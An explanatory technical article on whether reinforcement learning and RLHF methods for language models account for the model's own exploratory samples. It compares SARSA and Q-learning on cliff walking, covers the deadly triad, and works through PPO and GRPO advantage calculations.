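# Whether reinforcement learning from feedback accounts for a model's own exploratory outputs

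## Policies, exploration and learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model follow instructions, suit people's preferences or solve problems correctly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

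Learning by trial and error means taking some actions that are not the best by current estimates. When a learning rule estimates how good an action is, it can include the consequences of these exploratory actions, or it can assume that every later action will be the best one. The difference between these two approaches is well understood in small textbook problems. A language model's exploratory actions are its own sampled answers, and training methods differ considerably in how they treat them.

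### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives the small example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the learner's current situation, here the room's temperature. The *action* is what the learner does in that state, here switching the heater on or off. After each action the learner receives a number, the *reward*. Suppose the reward is 1 for each minute the room stays within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

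The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward. Many problems give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return after time $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Lambert's thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off more or less at random. After many rounds of practice, it has a sensible policy that gives "on" probability 1 below 70°F and "off" probability 1 otherwise.

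The *action value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ after that:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right].$$

The subscript matters because an action's value depends on the policy followed afterwards. Suppose three minutes remain, rewards are not discounted, and each wrong heater setting loses only that minute's reward of 1. Choosing the right setting now is worth 3 if the thermostat makes no mistakes afterwards. If its policy picks the wrong setting one minute in ten, the same action in the same state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8.

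*Exploration* means taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. A thermostat that always kept the heater off would never learn that heating a cold room brings reward. The simplest scheme, $\varepsilon$-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the best-rated action otherwise. An *exploratory output* is any sampled action (for a language model, any sampled response) other than the one the policy currently rates best.

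### A language model as a policy

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual way of putting text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt together with the *prefix*, the part of the response written so far. The action is the next token. The policy is the model's table of next-token probabilities. Appending the chosen token to the prefix fully determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The response ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length.

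Rewards in this setting are sparse. The reward is typically 0 for every token except the last, when the finished response receives a single score. Nearly all training set-ups also use $\gamma = 1$, so the return at every position in the response equals the final score.

Exploration comes from sampling. The model computes a number $z_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities by

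$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, has written "The capital is" and now gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15. In about fifteen draws out of a hundred the response goes on with "Sydney". That token is exploratory, and everything the model writes next has to follow from it.

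The $\varepsilon$-greedy thermostat has a best action and a separate rule for departing from it, so a programmer can switch off that rule and look at the policy that remains. A language model instead has a single distribution, and the 0.15 on "Sydney" is as much a part of the policy as the 0.8 on "Canberra". Removing the exploration would mean choosing a different policy, such as always writing the most probable token, and few people use the model that way.

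Work on preference training often takes a simpler view, in which the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ counts as one action. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Lambert describes the standard set-up as one in which the model answers a prompt drawn from a data set, the whole answer receives one score, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. Reinforcement learning texts call such a one-step problem a *bandit*. Nothing follows the action, so the value of a response is just its expected reward, and there is no later exploration to include or leave out. The same training run can also be described token by token. In that description, the value of a token depends on how the model writes the rest of the response, so later exploration affects it.

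### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a request for advice, so preference training learns a reward from examples. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard pipeline.

It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model learns to imitate good responses. The result is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Next, a person or another AI model judges two responses to each prompt, marking one as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as dispreferred ($y_l$). Both responses are typically sampled from the reference model.

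To turn comparisons into scores, the pipeline assumes that each response has an underlying reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give each response an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of the scores.

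The assumption that scores can represent judges' preferences can fail. If a majority of judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce their choices. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), which unifies several ways of training on fixed preference data, does not make this assumption in this part of its analysis, but most users of the pipeline do.

The *reward model* $r_\phi$ is a second network, which training fits to the comparisons by making the observed choices as probable as possible:

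$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

With the reward model in place, the last stage trains the policy itself. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

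$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on responses that the reference model would rarely give. Tajwar and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model makes errors, and without it, a policy trained to maximize the reward model's scores would exploit them.

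The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the best policy favours responses with higher reward. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of one half, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The objective is highest when the policy gives the better response 62 per cent of the time with $\beta = 2$, 88 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.99 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$. For any positive $\beta$, the best policy still gives the worse response some of the time. Some of a language model's variety is therefore optimal under this objective, unlike a thermostat's exploration, which its designer hopes to phase out.

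InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022, set the pattern for later recipes. According to Lambert, it used about 10,000 instruction examples, a reward model trained on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000. Recipes have since grown. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used roughly a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to reproduce all their skills. The reward in these later stages often comes from a checking program instead of a reward model, but the state, the action and the sampling work as before.

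### On-policy and off-policy, online and offline

Two pairs of terms describe where training data come from, and writers often run them together.

The *sampling policy* is the one that produced the actions or responses in the training data (reinforcement learning texts call it the behaviour policy). The *target policy* is the one that an update evaluates or improves. Learning is *on-policy* when the two are the same and *off-policy* when they differ. Training is *online* when it collects new responses as it runs, and *offline* when it uses a data set fixed beforehand.

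| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | REINFORCE: sample responses from the current policy, score them, make one update, discard them | Cannot last: after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the data |
| **Off-policy** | GRPO with a lagged sampler: an older copy of the policy writes the responses while the current copy learns from them | DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs |

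REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, raises the probability of sampled responses that score above average and lowers the probability of those that score below. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's mean. Its ordinary form is on-policy, and Yang and colleagues describe the lagged variant. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

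Real methods do not always fit into one cell. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, may update the policy several times on each batch of responses, so by the last update the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the batch. Yang and colleagues still class it as on-policy, because the drift within one batch is small and the algorithm corrects for it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a common online protocol in which the current policy writes two responses in every round, a judge labels them, and the pair is added to the data set that determines the next policy. Sampling is on-policy in every round, but after ten rounds nine tenths of the pairs come from older versions of the policy. In the online setting of *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), the current policy writes one response of each pair and a different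 sampling policy writes the other.

Usage varies more widely than the table shows. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "off-policy" for any training text that the current model did not write: human demonstrations, another model's solutions, or replayed answers from an earlier version of the same model. By that definition, imitating human-written answers is off-policy learning, although it involves no reward or value estimate. According to *Definitions*, the glossary to Lambert's book, researchers working on preference tuning often use "on-policy" for responses from the checkpoint that preference training starts from. A fixed data set can then count as on-policy throughout a training run, which the stricter definition rules out.

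"Online" is also ambiguous because the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains. Tajwar and colleagues therefore regard even PPO as a kind of offline learning, since the responses are new but the human judgements are not. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes the same objection but sets it aside, treating the reward model's output as a signal from the environment. PPO is online if the term is defined by new responses. The objection still matters for a different reason, since a fixed reward model has to score kinds of response that nobody compared when it was trained.

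### What accounting for exploratory outputs can mean

Whether a training method accounts for a model's exploratory outputs is three separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same method.

1. **Are the model's own outputs in the training data?** With REINFORCE and PPO they always are. With DPO it depends on who wrote the pairs. Preference data, as *Generalized Preference Optimization* notes, can come from a variety of sources, and a model trained on pairs from other models may never receive a judgement on anything it would itself write.

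2. **Does the value that the method estimates include the effects of later exploration?** This is the choice between 3 and 2.8 in the thermostat example. Among the classic algorithms, SARSA includes those effects and Q-learning leaves them out, even when both learn from the same exploratory actions. For a language model, the corresponding choice is whether a prefix is worth the average score of the endings that the model would sample, or the score of the best ending it could reach.

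3. **Does the update correct for a difference between the sampling policy and the target policy?** The usual tool is the *importance ratio*, the probability of an output under the target policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. If a response has probability 0.02 under the target policy and 0.01 under the sampling policy, the data contain it half as often as they should, and the ratio of 2 makes up for that by doubling its weight.

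Reweighting can only use responses that are in the data, so it cannot account for a response that the sampling policy never produces. A response that the policy produces once in a million draws will carry an enormous weight when it appears. *Coverage* is how well the sampling policy's responses include those that the target policy would give. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* treats poor coverage as the basic limit of offline methods, which can reach only behaviour that the reference model and the preference data already support well. It gives this limit as the reason for sampling new responses during training.

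## How SARSA and Q-learning value an exploratory action

In the thermostat example, the right setting was worth 3 without later mistakes and 2.8 with occasional ones. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his 1989 dissertation, estimates the value without later mistakes, while SARSA takes them into account. Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced SARSA as Modified Connectionist Q-Learning and tried it on a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They found its update rule more robust than that of standard Q-learning.

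### The two update rules

In their simplest form, both algorithms keep a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After every step the learner moves one entry of the table part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[\text{target} - Q(S_t,A_t)\right].$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The algorithms differ only in the target:

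$$\text{SARSA:}\quad R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1})$$

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)$$

Here $A_{t+1}$ is the action the learner actually takes next, exploratory or not. SARSA gets its name from the five items its update needs: state, action, reward, state, action. Both targets contain an entry from the same table, so each estimate rests partly on another estimate. Reinforcement learning texts call this *bootstrapping*. It lets the learner update after a single step, without waiting for the full return.

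If the learner always takes the best-rated action, $A_{t+1}$ is the action with the maximum value and the two rules are identical. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, point out that such a learner will not, in general, find the best policy, because it may never try the actions it needs to. They also note that it sometimes works very well in practice, citing a champion backgammon program.

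### One transition, three updates

The standard example for comparing the algorithms is cliff walking, from the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook. The learner crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1. A step onto the cliff has a reward of −100 and puts the learner back at the start. There is no discounting. The learner is $\varepsilon$-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so it chooses at random among the four directions 10 per cent of the time. Because a random choice can also be the best-rated direction, the learner takes that direction 92.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time.

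Suppose the learner is in the row just above the cliff and steps right from cell A, six steps from the goal, into cell B, five steps from the goal. The table holds the correct values for a learner that makes no more random moves. Stepping right from A has the value −6. In B, right has the value −5, up and left have −7, and down has −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the walk from the start. The learner then happens to draw "down" in B. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the entry for stepping right from A changes as follows.

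| Algorithm | Value used for cell B | Target | New entry for "right" in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | −113, for the action drawn | −114 | −60 |
| Q-learning | −5, for the best action | −6 | −6 |
| Expected Sarsa | −7.8, the average over the policy | −8.8 | −7.4 |

SARSA lowers the value of a good step because of the random step that followed it, whereas the Q-learning entry does not change. A single unlucky draw lowers the SARSA value far too much, but such draws are rare. Over many visits the average SARSA target is −8.8, which is the true value of stepping right from A for a learner that follows this policy in B, given the other values in the table.

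On the next step the learner goes over the cliff, and both algorithms update the entry for "down" in B. Q-learning therefore does learn from exploratory actions, since it records a value of −113 for stepping down, which it could learn only by taking that step. But its target for the move from A to B uses only the highest value in B, so this low value never affects cell A. In SARSA the low value does reduce the estimate in A, in proportion to how often the policy steps down.

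The third row of the table shows Expected Sarsa, which replaces the value of the sampled next action with an average over all the next actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid S_{t+1})\, Q(S_{t+1},a).$$

Expected Sarsa's estimates approach the same values as SARSA's, with less noise. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues prove that it converges under the same conditions as SARSA, and show that its updates have zero variance in a deterministic environment, which permits a step size of 1. In cliff-walking runs with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it outperformed SARSA and Q-learning at every step size. Over 100,000 episodes, SARSA performed well only when the step size was small.

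A programmer can choose the policy $\pi$ that Expected Sarsa uses to average over later actions separately from the policy the learner follows while collecting data. If $\pi$ is the greedy policy, the sum reduces to the maximum and Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning. Because the formula computes the average directly, it needs no importance ratio to correct for the difference between the two policies.

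### What happens at the cliff

The shortest route goes up one cell, along the cliff edge and down into the goal, 13 steps in all. It passes through ten cells that lie directly above the cliff. In each of them the learner has a 2.5 per cent chance of a random step down, so the chance of falling at least once on the way across is

$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 0.22.$$

After a fall, the learner starts again and faces the same risk, so it falls about 0.29 times per completed crossing and loses 29 points on average. The 13 steps of the crossing, the steps repeated after each fall, other random detours and the chance of falling by stepping right from the start cell bring the average return to roughly −50. The route along the top row takes 17 steps, but a random step there adds only a little time, so the same kind of calculation gives an average return of about −22.

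Q-learning learns the values of the edge route and keeps falling off it. SARSA learns to go around through the upper part of the grid. Sutton and Barto report that Q-learning therefore performs worse during training, although it learns the values of the optimal policy. *SARSA vs Q-Learning*, a draft tutorial with code for the experiment, gives training averages of around −17 for SARSA and −25 to −40 for Q-learning. Those figures are too favourable, since the top route earns −17 even with no random steps.

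The amount of exploration needed to change the best action depends on the problem. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, gives values for a small grid. Going up from the starting state is the better choice in this grid, but it leads through a place where random steps are heavily penalized.

| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up | Better action |
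|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, any exploration rate | 19.48 | 23.28 | Up |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 | Up |
| SARSA, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 | Right |

At 10 per cent exploration, SARSA's values are much lower than Q-learning's but lead to the same choice. SARSA's choice changes somewhere between 10 and 20 per cent. Accounting for exploration always changes the estimates in a problem like this one, but it changes behaviour only when the risk is large enough to reverse the order of two actions. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states in which the order reverses by a small margin. Without exploration, the better action in one state is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. When half of all actions are exploratory, the first action is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8.

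### What each algorithm converges to

For either algorithm's estimates to converge, the learner must store its values in a table and keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. Step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, and the rewards must have finite variance. The proofs by Singh and colleagues also assume a discount factor below 1, so they don't cover cliff walking as it is usually set up, with a discount factor of 1.

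Under these conditions, Q-learning converges to the optimal action values $Q^*$ whatever policy the learner follows, even one that chooses actions completely at random. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, however, only the estimates become optimal. The learner still acts $\varepsilon$-greedily, so in cliff walking it keeps falling off the edge for as long as it runs.

SARSA with a fixed $\varepsilon$ converges to a different set of values. For $m$ possible actions, Singh and colleagues' result comes down to

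$$\bar Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[(1-\varepsilon)\max_{b} \bar Q(s',b) + \frac{\varepsilon}{m}\sum_{b} \bar Q(s',b)\right],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of arriving in state $s'$. The bracket is the value of the next state to a learner that takes the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Singh and colleagues prove that ranking actions by $\bar Q$ gives the best policy available to a learner that has to keep exploring at this rate. Ranking them by $Q^*$ in general does not. If the exploration can never stop, SARSA's answer is the correct one and Q-learning's is a mistake.

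This theorem covers exploration schemes that set each action's probability solely by its rank, from best-rated to worst. It does not cover softmax sampling at a fixed temperature, which language models use, because those probabilities depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Singh and colleagues also find the fixed-exploration result somewhat self-contradictory. Convergence requires the step size to shrink to zero, so in the limit the learner still explores but can no longer learn from what it finds.

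The two algorithms reach the same answer if exploration fades away in the right manner. Singh and colleagues call a learning policy GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it tries every action infinitely often in every state that it keeps visiting, and if its probability of taking anything but the best-rated action goes to zero. Under a GLIE policy SARSA's values converge to $Q^*$ and its behaviour becomes optimal. The proof rewrites SARSA's target as Q-learning's target plus a gap:

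$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_b Q(S_{t+1},b) + \gamma\left[Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1}) - \max_b Q(S_{t+1},b)\right].$$

The bracketed term is zero whenever the next action is the best-rated one. Its average approaches zero as exploratory actions become rarer, so SARSA's update approaches Q-learning's on average. Q-learning also benefits from a GLIE policy, because its behaviour then becomes optimal along with its estimates.

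One schedule that satisfies both GLIE requirements, despite the tension between them, is $\varepsilon = c/n$, where $n$ counts the visits to the state and $c$ is between 0 and 1. With $c = 0.5$, the learner makes on average fewer than four random choices in its first thousand visits to a state, and about seven in its first million. The number grows without limit, as the theorem requires, but extremely slowly. With $\varepsilon = 0.5/n^2$, the learner makes on average only 0.82 random choices over unlimited visits, so an action that looked bad on its first trial may never be tried again. Even with $\varepsilon = c/n$, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and a run of practical length may end long before the learner has corrected its early mistakes.

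### Whether on-policy learning is safer

Whether on-policy learning is safer depends on what the learner does after training. People often call it safer because SARSA keeps away from the cliff. The returns below are for the two routes in cliff walking, with and without random steps.

| Route | Usually learned by | Return with 10% exploration | Return with no exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | Q-learning | about −50 | −13 |
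| Along the top row | SARSA | about −22 | −17 |

For a robot that will keep exploring while it works, the top route is much better, and SARSA will find it. A robot that trains in simulation and then always takes its best-rated action makes no random moves, so the detour would add four steps to every trip without making it safer. *On-Policy Learning* similarly recommends SARSA for an agent that explores in the world and Q-learning for one that learns beforehand and then stops exploring.

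*SARSA vs Q-Learning* makes the stronger claim that after training at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both algorithms score −13 once exploration is turned off. The choice between them would then matter only during training, but the claim conflicts with the convergence results. Turning exploration off changes the learner's actions but not its table of values. SARSA's table still has low values for the cells along the edge, so the learner still takes the longer route around them. Both algorithms reach −13 if exploration fades while learning continues, because SARSA's estimates then have time to change.

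SARSA's caution also depends on the exploration rate used in training. In the small grid from *On-Policy Learning*, a learner trained at 10 per cent exploration goes up. If its operators then raise the rate to 20 per cent without further training, it will still go up, although right is now the better action. An on-policy learner's values reflect its random behaviour during training, so any later change to that behaviour makes them out of date. A separate problem arises when an outside controller overrides the learner's actions, because the learner's own policy did not choose the replacements.

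Like Q-learning, SARSA learns about the cliff by stepping off it. Its advantage begins only after enough falls have lowered the values of the nearby cells. How strongly it avoids the edge also depends on the penalty for falling. If a designer set that penalty too low, the learner would walk along the edge under either rule.

### The price of learning about one policy from another's data

Q-learning can learn about the best policy from any sufficiently varied data, but it has drawbacks, one of which appears even when the values are stored in a table. Its target always uses the largest of several estimates, and when the estimates are noisy, the largest is probably too high. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a choice between going right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, and going left, which leads to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1. Going left is always a mistake,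 but some of the many noisy estimates are positive by luck, and Q-learning uses the largest of them. It strongly prefers left at first, and with fixed settings it still goes left about 5 per cent more often than it should at the end.

Double Q-learning counters Q-learning's overestimation of action values by keeping two separate tables. It uses one to pick the best action and the other to look up that action's value, so an estimate that is too high by chance in the first table does not also inflate the value used. SARSA can have the same bias, since an $\varepsilon$-greedy policy also favours the action with the highest estimate.

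A more serious problem arises when the table is too large to store. The learner then computes its estimates from a limited number of adjustable weights, such as those in a neural network. With this method, called *function approximation*, changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

A fragment of a problem shows what can go wrong. Two states share a single weight $w$. The first state's estimated value is $w$ and the second's is $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, with a reward of 0. Suppose $w = 10$, the step size is 0.1 and the discount factor is very close to 1. The first state's estimate of 10 looks too low beside the 20 that follows, so the update raises $w$ to about 11. That also raises the second state's estimate to 22, and the gap is now larger than before. Each repetition multiplies $w$ by

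$$1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1),$$

which is greater than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The estimates grow without limit although every reward is zero.

On-policy data would stop this, because a learner that reaches the second state also has to leave it, and the training data would include what came next. Suppose the episode ends there with a reward of 0. The estimate of 22 is then too high by 22, and because that estimate is $2w$, the correction lowers $w$ from 11 to 6.6. Over repeated episodes, $w$ shrinks to zero, the right answer. With off-policy data, the sampling policy may leave the second state by an action that the target policy would never take. That step is then irrelevant to the target policy's value, so it doesn't correct $w$.

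*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives a complete example of this fault. A common version has seven states and eight weights. Every reward is 0, so setting all the weights to zero gives the correct values exactly. The target policy always takes the action that leads to the seventh state. The sampling policy takes that action only one time in seven, and otherwise jumps to one of the other six states at random. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even if exact averages replace the sampled transitions. Convergence is guaranteed if each state is updated in proportion to how often the target policy would visit it.

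This failure comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which reinforcement learning texts call the *deadly triad*. Estimates can diverge when all three are present, but a method that avoids any one of them can be stable. Large problems require function approximation, which leaves bootstrapping or off-policy data to avoid. REINFORCE avoids bootstrapping by waiting for complete returns, as when it scores a finished response, while on-policy methods such as SARSA avoid off-policy data.

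The triad makes divergence possible but far from certain. Q-learning often samples actions with an $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, which stays close to the greedy target policy. By 2018, nobody had found a case of Q-learning diverging under that arrangement, but nobody had proved that it could not. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) later presented new ways to ensure stability, including a result for Q-learning with linear function approximation, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state.

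On-policy learning also has difficulties with function approximation. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that SARSA's weights must end up within a bounded region, but they may oscillate there without ever settling. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists SARSA and Q-learning among the algorithms that fail to converge on some simple problems, where the known failures are divergence or oscillation between the best and worst possible policies. Young (2020) showed that algorithms that choose actions by their estimated values can arrive at the worst possible policy, whether they use linear approximation or neural networks, and with or without bootstrapping. Avoiding the deadly triad keeps the estimates from growing without limit, but the resulting policy may still be bad.

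## What a partly written response is worth during preference training

SARSA and Q-learning differ only in the value they give to the state that follows an action. When a whole response counts as one action, no state follows it, and both estimates converge to the response's expected reward. The methods differ again when each token is an action, because the partly written response is then a state that needs a value.

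Researchers model a response either token by token or as a whole. *Back to Basics* (2024), which advocates simpler training methods, points out that PPO treats each token as an action while REINFORCE treats the whole response as one. It argues that modeling partial responses is unnecessary because only the finished response earns a meaningful reward and each token fully determines the next prefix. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that a policy over complete responses leaves out how a language model writes, one token at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) also models responses token by token, to interpret DPO as learning a value function.

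### A two-token example

Suppose a model can begin its response with token A or token B. After A, the model chooses the right next token with probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 1, and it chooses a wrong one with probability 0.1 and earns −5. After B, the reward is always 0.7.

| Value given to the rest of the response | A | B | Better first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over what the policy samples, as in SARSA | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 | 0.7 | B |
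| Best available ending, as in Q-learning | 1 | 0.7 | A |

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard definitions, under which the 0.4 is $V_\pi(s)$, the expected return from prefix $s$ if policy $\pi$ writes the rest. The 1 is $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return any policy could achieve from $s$.

If each complete response is treated as a single action, the example has three actions, worth 1, −5 and 0.7. SARSA and Q-learning give the same three values, so both rank "A, then the right token" first. But a language model has one probability for A, shared by the good ending and the bad ending, rather than a separate probability for each complete response. Training has to move that shared probability up or down.

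### The policy-gradient update

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO do not choose actions by looking up values. They adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward $J$. The policy gradient theorem, which Yang and colleagues give in general form, identifies this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\; Q_\pi(s_t,y_t)\right].$$

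Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the prefix before token $y_t$. The gradient of the log-probability is the change in parameters that makes the token more likely, and the action value scales that change. The formula uses $Q_\pi$, the value under the current policy with all its later sampling, rather than $Q^*$. REINFORCE replaces $Q_\pi$ with the reward of the finished response, which is correct on average but noisy.

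The same update results if the response counts as one action. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\, r(x,y).$$

Describing the whole response as one action therefore hides the choice between SARSA's and Q-learning's values but doesn't remove it. When the model slips, the reward of −5 makes both the slip and the A before it less likely.

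In the example, let $p$ be the probability of A and $q$ the probability of a slip after A. Then

$$J = p(1-6q) + 0.7(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 0.3 - 6q.$$

With $q = 0.1$ the derivative is −0.3, and training makes A less likely.

In practice the methods subtract a *baseline* from the reward to reduce noise. Any baseline that depends only on the prefix leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to 1 and so

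$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

The usual choice is an estimate of $V_\pi(s)$. The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is the *advantage*, the amount by which a token's expected reward exceeds the policy's average from that point. If the model begins with A half the time, its average reward is 0.55, so A's advantage is −0.15 and B's is +0.15.

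### PPO's value function

PPO trains a second network $V_\phi(s)$ to predict the final reward from a prefix. It trains this network on the model's own sampled responses, including their slips, so the prediction after A should approach 0.4. *TPPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of PPO for reasoning tasks, checks value predictions by sampling several continuations from the policy that wrote the response and averaging their rewards. This average estimates the same quantity as PPO's value network.

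PPO usually computes advantages by a formula called generalized advantage estimation. With no discounting and a single reward $R$ at the end, it reads

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \left[V_\phi(s_{t+l+1}) - V_\phi(s_{t+l})\right],$$

with $R$ in place of the value after the last token. If $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $R - V_\phi(s_t)$. If $\lambda = 0$, only $V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$ remains, which is bootstrapping of SARSA's kind. At neither setting does a maximum enter.

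The KL penalty can also affect these values. Lambert notes that many PPO implementations subtract it from the reward before computing advantages, whereas many GRPO implementations add it to the loss separately. In the PPO arrangement, a prefix's value reflects both the policy's later errors and its later KL penalties.

*VinePPO* (2024) tested how well PPO's network learns these values in mathematical solutions, measuring the true value of each step by averaging the rewards of 256 sampled continuations. The network often mistook hopeless positions for good ones and vice versa. Its accuracy started low and rose to 65 per cent, against 70–90 per cent for *VinePPO*'s own method, which replaces the network with averages over sampled continuations. For most of training, PPO's network was also close to chance at picking the best of several next steps. When $\lambda = 1$, such errors add noise but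 do not change the average update, because the network is only a baseline. With a smaller $\lambda$, they also bias the update.

### GRPO's group average

GRPO computes each response's advantage without a value network, by subtracting the mean reward of its group from its own reward. Every token in the response receives that advantage. RLOO, a close relative of REINFORCE, compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group.

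Suppose a group of twenty contains nine successful A responses, one slip and ten B responses. The mean reward is 0.55, so each successful A response has an advantage of +0.45, the slip −5.55 and each B response +0.15. Nine of the ten responses that begin with A beat the average, but the advantages of all ten sum to 4.05 − 5.55 = −1.5, so the update lowers the probability of A. The average advantage per A response is −0.15, which equals the advantage computed from $Q_\pi$.

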